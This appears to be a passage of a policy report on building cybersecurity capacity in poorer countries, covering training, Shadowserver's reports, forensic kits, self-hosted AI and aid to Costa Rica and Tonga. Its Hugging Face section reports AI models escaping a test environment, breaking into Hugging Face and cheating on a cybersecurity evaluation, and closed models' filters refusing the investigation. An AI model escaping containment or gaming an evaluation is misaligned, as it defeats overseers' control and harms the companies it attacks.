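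The World Bank reports that Bangladesh's team gave 67 technical sessions to more than 1,800 civil servants in 2021. One team can therefore teach many people, but these figures don't measure how much the civil servants remembered a year later. A country that relies on one or two trainers may also lose its course when they go, unless they leave good teaching materials behind.

Universities can train replacements in larger numbers. Hountomey and colleagues report that in 2011 Turkey's national team began running summer camps for students, including some from the social sciences. The team also helped two universities set up graduate programmes. Its experts taught many of the courses at first, then gradually taught less as the universities learned to manage alone. This is decent evidence that the teaching lasted, but not that graduates joined the national team or stayed in it.

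Egypt's team helped design and teach a cybersecurity track at a government-run technology institute. Hountomey and colleagues say such partnerships secured a continuous supply of talent for the team and the wider market, but they give no number of graduates or recruits. Tunisia's team compared what courses taught with the skills employers needed and proposed changes.

Training staff through universities is slow. N'Guessan (2026) reports in *Cybersécurité : L'Anssi et l'Esatic lancent un Master pour former les experts* that Côte d'Ivoire's national cybersecurity agency and a technical university launched a master's degree in July 2026. The degree is too new to have helped anyone. Even if it succeeds, it may not reduce how often public employees leave. Its main benefit is that a response team can replace them more cheaply and banks can hire graduates instead of the team's staff.

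### The regional school in Dakar

A small country may not have enough students or teachers for its own course, but several countries can share one at a regional school. The best-known example in West Africa is in Dakar. The foreign ministers of Senegal and France ceremonially launched it in November 2018, according to Pulse's *Senegal launches African 'cyber-security' school*. It was fully operational by 2021, when it gave 45 courses to nearly 400 people, according to *Regionally Oriented National School of Cybersecurity*, an entry in Cybil Portal's database of capacity-building projects. The courses lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and the students included police officers, judges, soldiers and technical staff.

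The school has grown since. In 2025, it trained 781 people from 33 African countries in 39 courses, according to the French foreign ministry's *Livret des écoles soutenues par la DCSD* (2026), a booklet on the schools that France supports. The courses totalled 226 days, or about six days each.

| Subject in 2025 | Courses | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting cybercrime | 18 | 350 |
| Cybersecurity | 10 | 198 |
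| Governance of cyberspace | 7 | 181 |
| Digital intelligence | 4 | 52 |

These attendance figures come from one of the school's two founders. Governments keep sending people, which shows that they want the places, but the figures don't measure how many trainees still do the work or whether their teams got better at it. France and Senegal could find out quite cheaply how many still do the work by asking the people who trained in 2021 where they work now.

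The school also trains few people per country, an average of about 24 in 2025 across police, courts, ministries and response teams. A similar French-backed centre in Montenegro serves six countries in the western Balkans and trained more than 470 people that year, or about 78 per country. The centre has also set up two university programmes with a French university. The Balkan countries are mostly richer, so the centre's results may not be repeatable in West Africa, but it has a better chance of training replacements for staff who leave.

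The school in Dakar began in rooms at Senegal's national school of administration, with a plan to move to a new town about 30 kilometres away. More than seven years later, it still had no dedicated premises, though the French ministry expected it to receive them soon. The school grew anyway, perhaps because it depends more on its teachers, who include two French experts, than on its building.

Côte d'Ivoire opened a second regional centre in November 2026, for West, Central and East Africa. According to allAfrica's *La Côte d'Ivoire inaugure un centre de cybersécurité à vocation régionale* (2026), the American technology company Cybastion took five years to plan and open it, and will run training and an operations centre there. The centre has no results yet. Governments that send staff there would be wise to ask whether the courses teach skills that work with any company's products.

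### Mentors who stay

A resident mentor is an experienced responder who works inside a team for months, teaching while helping with real incidents. A mentor who notices that nobody saves the logs, for example, can show the team how to do it during the next case. This should suit people too busy for a course. It is expensive, though, and if the mentor does the difficult work, the team may learn very little.

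Bills and colleagues found that most national teams would have liked more one-to-one coaching when they were starting out. Those that got advice, often for a fee, had mixed experiences. Some advisers didn't understand how the government worked, recommended software that was hard to maintain, or set a pace the new team couldn't keep up with. The advice also often stopped once the team opened, before most of the staff turnover would have happened.

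A cheaper version is to pair a new team with an established one abroad. APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, has done this for new teams in the Pacific islands. Hountomey and colleagues report that the teams in Tonga and Vanuatu have expanded their services, and that Tonga's now plays a vital part in police investigations. The teams also had grants, workshops and other partners, so it is impossible to tell how much the pairing contributed.

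Gabon has tried something between a course and mentoring. From January to September 2026, government staff studied attackers' methods with experts from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, according to allAfrica's *ANINF x MITRE* (2026). Nine months give people time to try a technique at work, make mistakes and ask questions, which a four-day course does not. The first group received its certificates in September, so the number who stay for three years will not be known until 2029.

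## Tools: Shadowserver's free reports, forensic kits and self-hosted AI

Tools can do some of the work of a team that keeps losing staff, and a donor can deliver them faster than it can train an analyst. But they stay useful only if the recipient also contributes something.

| Tool | What arrives free or as a gift | What the recipient must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver's reports | A daily list of vulnerable and infected machines | Software to sort the list, contact details for network owners, and a way to make owners act |
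| Forensic kit for phones and computers | Hardware, software and the first licence | Licence renewals, trained operators and records that a court will accept |
| Self-hosted AI model | The model itself | Powerful computers, reliable electricity, good logs and people who can catch mistakes |

### How a scan becomes a daily list

Shadowserver, the non-profit that gave INTERPOL data on vulnerable machines, sends national response teams a free daily list of the machines in their country that criminals have broken into or could break into. It began in 2004 with only volunteers. It now has full-time staff and infrastructure in 80 countries, according to the APNIC Foundation's *Support for Shadowserver 2024*.

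The method is set out in Shadowserver's *ECOWAS Region* (2026), a report on the twelve members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS):

1. Shadowserver's computers try to connect to about 3.7 billion internet addresses in the older IPv4 system and about two billion in the newer IPv6. They do this more than 150 times a day.
2. The replies often give away a machine's make, model and software. Shadowserver compares these with known flaws and looks for traces that intruders leave behind.
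3. It works out which country each address is in.
4. The national team gets the list for its whole country. A bank or hospital can also sign up for the part that covers its own network.
5. The national team finds out who runs each machine and warns them. Shadowserver leaves this step to the team.

Shadowserver finds many infected machines without scanning. Malicious software regularly contacts a domain that the criminals control for instructions. If a court takes the domain from them, Shadowserver can run it instead and record the address of every machine that connects. Police also share what they find on seized servers. In June 2026 they obtained almost 30 million passwords and other credentials stolen by a program called StealC, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026), and Shadowserver passed on parts of the data so that owners could clean their computers.

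The lists are just as useful when the attacker uses AI, since an unpatched router is an easy way in for anybody.

### What the scans found in Africa

INTERPOL reports that Shadowserver found more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa in 2025. South Africa had 43.6% of them, Kenya 11.9% and Nigeria 9.1%. Many were in old routers, badly set up document systems and virtual private networks, which let staff connect to an office network remotely. The flaws were publicly known, so most owners could probably have fixed them by updating software or changing settings.

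Six thousand is surprisingly few for a continent with about 570 million internet users. INTERPOL doesn't explain what it counted, and the figure may cover only the most serious flaws. Infections are much more common. Shadowserver saw an average of more than 80,000 infected addresses a day in the ECOWAS countries alone between October 2024 and April 2025.

Shadowserver counts each IP address as one device. But mobile operators often put many customers behind a single address, and a device can change address during the day, so the true number of devices could be higher or lower. Four of the ten most common infections were Android malware, much of it probably on household devices. A national team can usually reach the owners of those devices only through their internet providers.

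### Who pays for it

Shadowserver (2025) thanked the British foreign ministry and the American philanthropist Craig Newmark first among its supporters. The German foreign ministry and the European Commission commissioned the project behind the ECOWAS report. A national team pays nothing for the service and has no say in whether it continues.

According to Shadowserver's *Continuing Our Africa and Indo-Pacific Regional Outreach*, a British-funded project that began in 2021 extended its coverage in Africa by 5.4 million addresses. The project also paid for 85 more decoy machines, which record attacks, in 28 countries. Project work was due to stop on 31 March 2022, according to Shadowserver's *Request For VPS Hosting*, an email asking network operators to host some of these machines.

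Shadowserver's free reports continued after the project ended. Shadowserver listed 132 national teams as recipients in a later post, and by 2026 it had 201. Most donated tools could not match that record, but all 201 teams would lose the reports at once if the funders withdrew.

### Whether anyone fixes the machines

National teams in seven of the twelve ECOWAS countries subscribe to Shadowserver's free reports: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. Two of the other five countries have no defined national team, so the remaining three apparently have a team that doesn't subscribe.

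Shadowserver has come across national teams that get the data but lack the technical skills to use it. A team needs software that reads the list each morning, groups the addresses by owner and emails each owner. Free programs such as IntelMQ can do much of this, but somebody has to install and maintain them. Arctic Security offers qualifying national teams a commercial alternative, free for the first year and at a reduced price afterwards. The Gambia's team takes part, so it will need a budget for the tool once the free year ends.

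The best regional clue about whether device owners act on warnings is discouraging. In late 2023, intruders began planting a malicious program called BadCandy on Cisco network devices around the world. A year or more later, Shadowserver was still finding it on almost 500 devices in the ECOWAS countries on an average day. Most were in Côte d'Ivoire, whose national team subscribes to Shadowserver's reports. The owners may not have received the warnings, or may have ignored them. Intruders can also reinfect a cleaned device if nobody has fixed the original flaw.

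Australia's signals intelligence agency ran a national campaign against the same program. It wrote to the owners of infected devices, or to their internet providers if it couldn't identify the owners, with instructions to update and restart the devices. It then sent more batches of warnings and watched the number of infected devices fall over several months.

The ECOWAS report doesn't give remediation rates, the share of reported machines that owners fix. Researchers have measured these rates for other warnings, and the results vary widely. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a paper on warning large numbers of owners, cites a 2016 study that sent 9,918 emails to network operators. The emails covered industrial control systems, firewall gaps, and machines that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Operators fixed at most 18% of the reported machines.

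A campaign that went through national teams did far better. Name servers are computers that translate web addresses into numerical ones, and the campaign concerned those set up to let strangers change their records. The researchers warned some teams in 2017. In 2018 they wrote to 168 national teams with a link to a page where each could compare its progress with the others'. After three campaigns, owners had fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains and 53.59% of the vulnerable name servers, according to *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024).

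One name server can handle thousands of domains, so a few large operators may account for most of the first figure. The researchers also contacted every national team with vulnerable machines in its country, so there was no uncontacted group for comparison. Owners would have replaced some of the servers anyway. Still, repairs sped up after the 2018 emails, which suggests the emails helped.

Neither study tested Shadowserver's daily lists. A single warning about one flaw is easier to act on than thousands of entries every morning, so the rate for the lists could well be lower than in the 2018 campaign.

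Even when a warning arrives, it may not lead to a repair. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed web-hosting companies to find out why. The companies often strictly separated their own duties from their customers' and treated flaws in a customer's website as the customer's responsibility.

Shadowserver wants governments to require public bodies and critical infrastructure operators to fix critical flaws within 15 days, as the US requires of its federal agencies. Such a law would at least put some legal obligation behind the national team's emails. Shadowserver's public dashboard has two years of figures for each country, so a donor could check for free whether the number of vulnerable machines falls after a team subscribes.

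A fairly small country can run an automatic warning service. The Dominican Republic's national team, one of the sixteen that Hountomey and colleagues surveyed, already offers one to organisations that register their addresses.

### Forensic kits

A forensic kit costs more to maintain. An investigator connects a seized phone to a device that tries to get past the lock, copies the contents and sorts them into searchable messages, photos and locations. Phone makers keep fixing the security flaws these devices rely on, so the kit needs frequent updates, which require a paid licence. Depending on the contract, an expired licence ends the updates or stops the software altogether. A unit that can't renew soon won't be able to open newer phones.

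Licences commonly cost thousands of dollars a year, which is a lot for a small unit when some national teams have less than $10,000 for all their tools. Computers are cheaper to examine because free programs such as Autopsy can search a copied disk. The unit still needs a workstation, disks for the copies and a write blocker, which stops the investigator's computer from changing the original disk.

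A court must also be able to trust the copy. When investigators copy a disk, they calculate a hash, a long number derived from the data. Anyone with the copy can calculate the hash again before the trial to check that nothing has changed, because changing even one character would produce a different number. Phones are harder to verify this way, because a phone that is switched on keeps changing its own data. The operator may have to explain in court what the tool did and why the result is reliable. If the only trained operator now works in traffic policing, the prosecutor may have nobody to explain this, even if the copy is good.

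INTERPOL reports that many African units have outdated or incompatible tools and often can't preserve evidence to international standards. Some of the 34 countries that apparently called their forensic tools insufficient therefore probably have an old kit, but INTERPOL doesn't distinguish them from countries that never had one. A donor would need to know which countries already have a kit, since an old one may only need a new licence.

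In December 2025 INTERPOL held its first mobile forensics workshop in Africa, in Harare, with British funding. The workshop taught investigators to extract evidence from smartphones and provided tools. INTERPOL doesn't say who will pay to keep the tools up to date. It recommends that police report how much of their evidence courts admit, which would be a better measure of a kit's value than the number of kits delivered.

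INTERPOL also recommends regional forensic centres for countries with few resources. A shared laboratory would spread the cost of licences and give its operators enough cases to stay in practice. But police would have to send phones abroad and then prove that nobody had tampered with them on the way.

### The surveillance objection

A forensic kit that opens a fraudster's phone can also open a journalist's and reveal the names of their sources. Cybercrime units are well placed to misuse these kits because they often investigate what people say online. Zambia's 2025 cybercrime law, for example, covers online harassment as well as fraud, and a government could stretch a harassment offence to include criticism.

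Donated forensic tools can be misused. One example comes from Serbia, a richer country than most that need such help. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian authorities had used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of a journalist and activists, and had then put spyware on some of the phones. The interior ministry had received Cellebrite equipment through a project that Norway funded and a UN agency managed.

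Besides forensic kits, INTERPOL recommends that governments budget for IMSI catchers, which imitate a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them. The police can then identify the SIM cards in the area and follow a particular one. The device picks up every phone in range, including those of people who have nothing to do with the case. INTERPOL attaches no requirement for warrants or independent oversight to this recommendation.

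The case for giving IMSI catchers to a cybercrime unit is fairly weak. They can help police find a local scammer whose number they already know, but they are useless against a ransomware gang on another continent, and police can also use them very effectively to identify people at a demonstration.

Requests for forensic kits are harder to refuse, because police may need to examine a blackmailer's phone to help a teenager threatened with fake sexual images. A repressive government may also be able to buy the equipment itself, although a donation saves it money and makes owning the equipment look respectable.

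Donors usually try to reduce the risk before giving anything. British officials must assess the human rights risks of helping foreign police, and US law bars assistance to security units credibly implicated in gross human rights violations. These checks are worth having, but they can't control what happens to a kit five years later under a different government.

Licences give vendors and donors more control over a kit after delivery. In February 2025, Cellebrite said it had stopped some Serbian customers from using its products. Renewals can therefore protect the public from a dishonest unit, although they are a heavy burden for most others. A donor could pay for each year's licence only after an independent inspector had matched the kit's log of searches to court warrants. This would not work for a phone tracker that runs without renewals.

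### How Hugging Face analysed an attack with its own AI

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

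Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with closed models from commercial developers. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Staff used the model to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

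Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. The company didn't know at the time which model had attacked it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare article, identifies the attackers as OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test environment to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

The case is good evidence that an open-weight model can do this work when closed models refuse. It is weaker evidence on speed and accuracy, because Hugging Face reported no error rate and no parallel analysis by people. Hugging Face also employs far more AI specialists than any small response team, and it had brought in outside forensic experts.

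### What a small team would need

The first obstacle is memory. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), and a computer has to hold all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Storing each parameter in fewer bytes saves memory but can make the model less accurate. The table shows the memory needed for the parameters alone, with a 27-billion-parameter model for comparison.

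| Storage per parameter | GLM-5.2 | A model with 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 1,506 GB | 54 GB |
| 1 byte | 753 GB | 27 GB |
| Half a byte | 377 GB | 14 GB |

An ordinary office laptop has about 16 GB of memory. One reader commented under Hugging Face's post that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers can run GLM-5.2. Each has 128 GB, so the most compressed version would fit in their combined 512 GB. Another reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough. That is probably the more useful question for a team with little money, since a single good graphics card could run a model of that size. A team could test the smaller model on the logs of an incident the team has already solved.

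A larger server with eight data-centre graphics processors can draw 10 kilowatts or more and needs cooling. A team with frequent power cuts would also have to pay for a generator and fuel.

The team also needs logs. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the attacker did, but a provincial hospital may keep its logs for a few days or not at all. Even the best model would then have nothing to analyze. Buying a cheap computer to store the hospital's logs could be worth more than paying for the AI.

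A log can be too long for a language model to read at once. If each event took 300 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), 17,000 events would come to about 5 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 can reportedly take in 1 million at a time. Someone would have to split the log into batches and make sure the model didn't miss connections between them.

Language may matter less for logs than for other evidence, because commands and error messages look much the same everywhere. But a fraud case might depend on voice messages in Bemba or Wolof, which a model that handles server logs well could still get wrong. A team should test the model on real messages with a fluent speaker before relying on it.

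The hardest part of using a model to analyse logs is catching its errors. A model can invent an address that was never in the log, and if the team shares it as an indicator, other organisations may block a harmless machine. Requiring the model to cite the log line behind every finding makes such mistakes easy to spot.

Missed events are harder to find. The team could have an analyst read 300 of the events that the model called harmless. If all 300 are harmless, the team can be about 95% confident that the model missed no more than 1% of that group (3 ÷ 300). In a log of 17,000 events, that could still be up to 170 missed events. The check would take five hours at one minute per event, so the team would still need a skilled analyst.

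Several countries could share one machine and the staff to run it. ECOWAS members are already planning a regional centre for sharing threat information, and Shadowserver notes that they could split its costs. Each country would then have to send its victims' data to the centre, losing some of the privacy that Hugging Face kept by doing the work in-house.

### Who gets the restricted models

Developers withhold some of their most capable cybersecurity models from the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected outsiders access so they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Uren describes the recipients as top-tier security firms and researchers working on major open-source projects. A five-person national team in a poor country doesn't fit that description, though a developer could give one access another way.

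Poor countries do benefit indirectly, since everyone can install the resulting fixes. But there are now many to install. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July 2026, and Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. Each published fix also helps attackers work out what was wrong with the old version. A country where routers go unpatched for years could therefore become less safe, at least for a while, as AI finds more flaws.

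Direct access would also help with investigations. Closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests during an emergency, even though it is a well-known American company. A developer could avoid this by approving national teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them.

The developer would need a way to check which teams are real national teams. Shadowserver's list of recipients covers 175 countries, so using it would be fairer to small teams than requiring membership of FIRST, the worldwide association of response teams. Only five of the twelve ECOWAS countries have a national team in FIRST, and the requirement would exclude The Gambia and Sierra Leone, whose teams already receive Shadowserver's reports.

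Approved access would spare a team the cost of hardware, but the team would have to send victims' data abroad, and the developer could withdraw the service at any time. A downloaded model has neither problem. In July 2026, Uren reported that the American government was preparing action against Chinese AI companies and that the Chinese government was considering export controls on open-weight models. A team that already had a copy of GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever either government decided, but might not be able to get a newer model.

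## Emergency help after a national attack: Costa Rica and Tonga

Once attackers have encrypted a government's computers, the government needs experienced people within days, and free tools are little use. A small state may have to bring those people in from abroad, as Costa Rica did in 2022 and Tonga did in 2025. The United States also paid for a large programme in Costa Rica afterwards, so that case gives some idea of whether emergency aid leaves a country better able to cope with the next attack. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either attack, but the repairs would have been much the same if it had.

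### Two gangs in six weeks

Conti, a Russian ransomware gang, attacked the Costa Rican government in April 2022. It tried to break into public bodies almost every day from 18 April to 2 May, according to a timeline in a WIRED article that Q Costa Rica reposted. The finance ministry shut down its systems and postponed the tax filing deadline. Customs also stopped working normally, and importers waited ten days for a paper form that then took days to process.

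Costa Rica's chamber of foreign trade estimated losses of $125 million. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited research centre, dates the estimate to 19 April, one day after its timeline begins. Nobody could have counted the losses by then, so the figure is best treated as an early guess.

Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. The decree covered the entire public sector, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack*. Such a declaration can let a government hire and buy faster than its normal rules allow.

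At the end of May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs Costa Rica's public hospitals, and staff went back to paper. The hospital in Ciudad Neily took months to clean its computers and restore its electronic systems. The attacks that year also delayed government employees' pay, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023).

The United States sent Costa Rica law enforcement, intelligence and diplomatic support. A year later, an American official told reporters that a team of experts had gone "immediately" (Defense One, 2023). That is the donor's own account, and even if it is accurate, the help didn't keep Hive out of the hospitals six weeks after Conti's first attacks. A visiting team can clean one ministry's network fairly quickly, but securing a whole government takes longer.

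### The $25 million package

The larger aid package came almost a year after the first attack. In late March 2023, the White House announced $25 million for a national security operations centre and better protection for government systems (Watson, 2023, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*). A security operations centre is a group of analysts who watch many organisations' networks for signs of attack, usually day and night. The money would also buy training, hardware and software, but Congress still had to approve it (Security Magazine, *US announces $25M to bolster Costa Rica's cybersecurity*).

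Costa Rica's response team handled more than 700,000 alerts between May and December 2022, according to The Tico Times, or about 2,900 a day. Most alerts in a system like this are false alarms or repeats, so the figure is better evidence of the need for good sorting software than of the number of attacks.

In August 2023, the American military added $9.8 million over three years for a second operations centre, in the public security ministry. U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023) gives a target opening date of 2026. Two centres in two ministries could back each other up, but would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

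Few countries get this much. The World Bank's cyber spending over a whole decade averaged a little over $4 million per country. Costa Rica is also a favourable case economically. The World Bank classed it as upper-middle-income when Conti attacked and moved it into the high-income group in 2025. It belongs to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and had the fastest economic growth of any member in 2024, according to Estado de la Nación's *Sinopsis* (2025). It still counted as a low-resource state in 2022 because it couldn't handle the attacks alone. A programme that worked in Costa Rica could easily fail in Malawi, where the government would struggle to pay the analysts once the donor left.

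### What remained in Costa Rica

Costa Rica's science and technology ministry, MICITT, runs the national response team. In 2025 the ministry had a permanent cybersecurity directorate of 21 people, according to its *Memoria 2025-2026*. The ministry says the directorate replaced the emergency arrangements and helped the government end the state of emergency. The directorate is the best evidence that some of the capacity lasted, since permanent posts can outlive a donor's project.

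Twenty-one people is still a small staff for a service that runs day and night. Covering one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. Keeping two analysts on duty at all times would use about ten of the 21. The other eleven would have to handle serious incidents, write policy and advise the rest of the public sector.

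MICITT reports that the American project gave ministries and essential services advanced security software, technical support and training. But in 2025, more than two years after the announcement, the project was still unfinished, and officials were reviewing how much money the United States had yet to pay out so that they could complete it.

Costa Rica also still relied on foreign help for forensic skills. The European Union donated equipment for a forensic laboratory and ran its first specialist course in June 2025. South Korean trainers taught digital forensics to about 25 officials that September. This help adds to the country's capacity, but MICITT reports only who attended and what equipment arrived, so we can't tell from its reports how many cases the laboratory has helped to solve.

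MICITT also cites a 2025 report that put Costa Rica among the five most mature countries for cybersecurity in Latin America and the Caribbean. An Estonian-run index ranks it 71st in the world, according to NCSI's *Costa Rica*. The two rankings could both be right, but neither tests emergency response well. The Estonian index, for example, gives credit for having an official national strategy.

Costa Rica's comptroller's office, the Contraloría General de la República (2023), audited the health ministry in a report dated 29 May 2023, almost exactly a year after Hive's attack. It found that the ministry did not manage cyber risk, exposed information about how its systems worked, and had weak system security.

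The audit can't show whether the aid worked, because the health ministry is separate from the fund that runs the hospitals and the American package was only two months old, but it does show that basic problems remained in an important ministry after a year of national emergency. An audit of the security centre would be much more useful, but published ones are hard to find.

### The fuel company in 2024

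Costa Rica's new defences were tested on 27 November 2024, when the state fuel company RECOPE discovered ransomware on its systems. The attack disabled the systems the company used to take payments, so staff had to sell fuel manually and work late into the night, The Record reported. Tankers queued, but the country had enough fuel.

MICITT sent its own experts to the company and asked the United States for help. The State Department sent a team through FALCON, a new rapid-response programme. The team arrived about 36 hours after the request, according to The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program*. It combined officials with staff from two private companies, and it stayed for about ten days before helping online until mid-December. Together with the Costa Ricans, the team investigated the attack, removed the intruders, restored data from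 backups and tightened security. The visit cost about $500,000.

RECOPE had trouble for days, compared with months after Conti's attack in 2022. The Costa Rican minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, gave part of the credit to measures the country had already taken, such as keeping backups on separate servers. But the comparison makes the new defences look more effective than they were, because RECOPE was one company and Conti had attacked much of the government.

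The investigation also found that the gang, RansomHub, had got in through a phishing email and stayed in the network for several months before anyone noticed. Costa Rica had become better at recovering from an attack, but it had failed to detect this one early. It is unclear whether the national centre was monitoring RECOPE at the time. If it wasn't, extending its monitoring to the state companies would be a sensible next step.

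In late November, other intruders carried out an espionage attack on Costa Rica's immigration directorate and also attacked the broadcaster Repretel, according to *Costa Rica-US cybersecurity collaboration uncovers Chinese espionage*, an article in the American military magazine Diálogo Américas. A directorate of 21 people would have found it hard to investigate all three incidents alone.

### Tonga's hospitals go back to paper

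Tonga has about 100,000 people. The World Bank classes it as upper-middle-income, but it has very few security specialists and struggles to keep them. Its national health information system was a donor project that the Asian Development Bank helped introduce in 2019, and it went live in 2021, according to RNZ's *Tonga's health system hit by cyberattack* (2025).

On Sunday 15 June 2025, Tonga's National Health Information System stopped working. The head of the hospital's computer department thought she had fixed it, but it soon failed again. The health ministry then called Datec, a company in Fiji, which found a ransom note. The health minister, 'Ana 'Akau'ola, described these events in Matangi Tonga's *Ransomware attack takes down Tonga’s National Health Information System* (2025). She said the department head had cried and seemed to blame herself.

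The attackers demanded $1 million, which the government refused to pay. Doctors wrote their notes on paper and asked patients to bring their medical cards. Siasau (2025) reported in *Doctors revert to paper records while health system hackers demand ransom* that doctors often knew their long-term patients personally, which helped. A doctor treating an unfamiliar patient might not know about an allergy or an existing prescription.

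The ministry asked for help through the Australian High Commission, and RNZ's *Tonga's health system 'fully restored' after cyber attack with Australia's help* (2025) reports that it did so within 48 hours. The Record's *Tonga Ministry of Health hit with cyberattack affecting website, IT systems* reports that the Australians arrived on Thursday 19 June. Up to half of the four-day wait may therefore have passed before anyone asked for help. A small hospital could save some of that time by writing down whom to phone when a repair fails.

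### How the Australian team worked

Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, leads the country's visiting Cyber RAPID (Rapid Assistance for Pacific Incidents and Disasters) teams, whose members come from several government agencies and private companies. The teams go only when a Pacific government asks. DFAT's *Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* page gives the budget as A$26.2 million, about US$17 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *Australia to form rapid cyber assist teams for Pacific Islands*.

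In Tonga, the visitors worked with the hospital's computer staff and the national response team, CERT Tonga. Nine days after the attack, they were still assessing the damage and expecting more experts. They isolated the breach and rebuilt the system from a backup. In Kaniva Tonga's *Backup system accelerates Tonga health system recovery after cyberattack says minister* (2025), 'Akau'ola said that a backup existed, correcting many Tongans' belief that there was none. Without a usable backup, even a very good team might have had no records to restore.

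Kaniva Tonga puts the recovery time at two weeks, while Talanoa O Tonga's *National Health Information System fully restored three weeks after cyber‑attack* puts it at more than three. The longer figure is more likely, because hospital staff were still relying on handwritten notes on 7 July, when RNZ (2025) reported on the recovery. The Australians then went home, probably after about three weeks. The system was working when they left. The minister described the tasks left for local staff as minor, but said some gaps remained.

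The attackers used ransomware from INC Ransom, a group that rents its software to other criminals. The team could draw on experience with the group that a Tongan analyst could hardly have had. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *INC Ransom affiliate model enabling targeting of critical networks*, a joint advisory from the Australian, New Zealand and Tongan response agencies, reports that Australian responders dealt with 11 incidents involving the group between July 2024 and December 2025. It also reports that the group attacked a health organisation in New Zealand a month before the attack on Tonga.

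Many of the group's methods are ordinary. Its affiliates get in through phishing, unpatched machines or stolen passwords, and they use common software to compress the data they steal. The agencies' long list of the group's methods doesn't include AI.

The advisory also named a suspect, Roman Khubov, in March 2026. Kaniva Tonga's *Joint Australia NZ probe identifies Roman Khubov in Tonga health ransomware attack* (2026) calls him the hacker behind the attack, but the agencies said only that he controlled the infrastructure the attackers used to take the data out. This finding was useful to Tonga, which would have found it hard to trace servers abroad on its own. The advisory was the first technical advisory Australia had signed with a Pacific country.

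### Tonga a year later

Tonga had worked with Australia on cybersecurity long before the attack. In 2017, the two countries' response teams signed an agreement to share information, according to Matangi Tonga's *Tonga signs with Australia to manage Cyber Security* (2017). Australia had also paid to strengthen CERT Tonga, as DFAT's *Government of Tonga* describes. These contacts probably made it easier to ask for help, but Tonga still could not recover its main health system alone.

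By June 2026, Tonga had joined a British-funded INTERPOL programme for the region but was still dealing with the weaknesses the attack had exposed, according to Kaniva Tonga's *As cybercrime surges new regional fund could help Tonga bolster cyber security* (2026). The police minister at the time of the attack had complained that government bodies left network security to one organisation instead of working on it together. He wanted more standardised and centralised networks. Centralised networks would be easier for a tiny team to monitor, but an intruder could also reach more of them.

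The next major step came in September 2026, fifteen months after the attack, when the United States agreed to fund a study of Tonga's data centres and networks as part of a plan to move important government data into the cloud. The company CyberCX USA is carrying out the study (Maea, 2026, *United States strengthen Tonga’s cybersecurity infrastructure*). It was meant to give Tonga options for a safer system, which had not yet been built.

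Vanuatu had a wider outage in 2022, when ransomware crippled many of its government departments and some officials and hospital workers had to use pen and paper. Australian experts flew in then too, according to The Fiji Times' *Pacific cyber threats*. Australia had no standing programme for sending such help until it announced the RAPID teams the following year.

### Comparing the rescues

| | Costa Rica, 2022 | RECOPE, 2024 | Tonga, 2025 |
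|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of foreign experts | "Immediately", according to a US official | About 36 hours after the request | Four days after the attack |
| Disruption | Months in some hospitals | Days | More than three weeks |
| Money | $25 million, announced almost a year later | About $500,000 | Part of a A$26.2 million regional programme |
| Local work | Hospital staff kept care going on paper | MICITT's own experts went first | Hospital staff and CERT Tonga worked beside the visitors |
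| About a year later | American package newly announced | Directorate of 21, American project unfinished | Joining new programmes, weaknesses remain |

The two countries differed most in what happened after the visit. Costa Rica created permanent posts and could send its own people to RECOPE before the Americans landed. Tonga recovered its records and formed closer ties with Australia, but no published evidence shows a similar increase in staff. The American money probably helped Costa Rica, but its government was also richer and had more reason to act because its emergency was much worse, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement the $25 million bought.

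Neither country had full control over the help it received. The State Department funds and runs the Costa Rican programme, and the Australian foreign ministry leads the RAPID teams. Donors also have their own reasons for offering help. Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, spoke openly of using FALCON to build support for American technology. Tonga Independent's *Cyber Attack on Tonga Health System Traced* notes that countries that help build and protect Pacific networks also influence their design. A government can accept emergency help and still put later contracts out to open tender, but it may find it awkward to turn down a country that has just helped its hospitals.

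### Should rich countries keep teams on standby?

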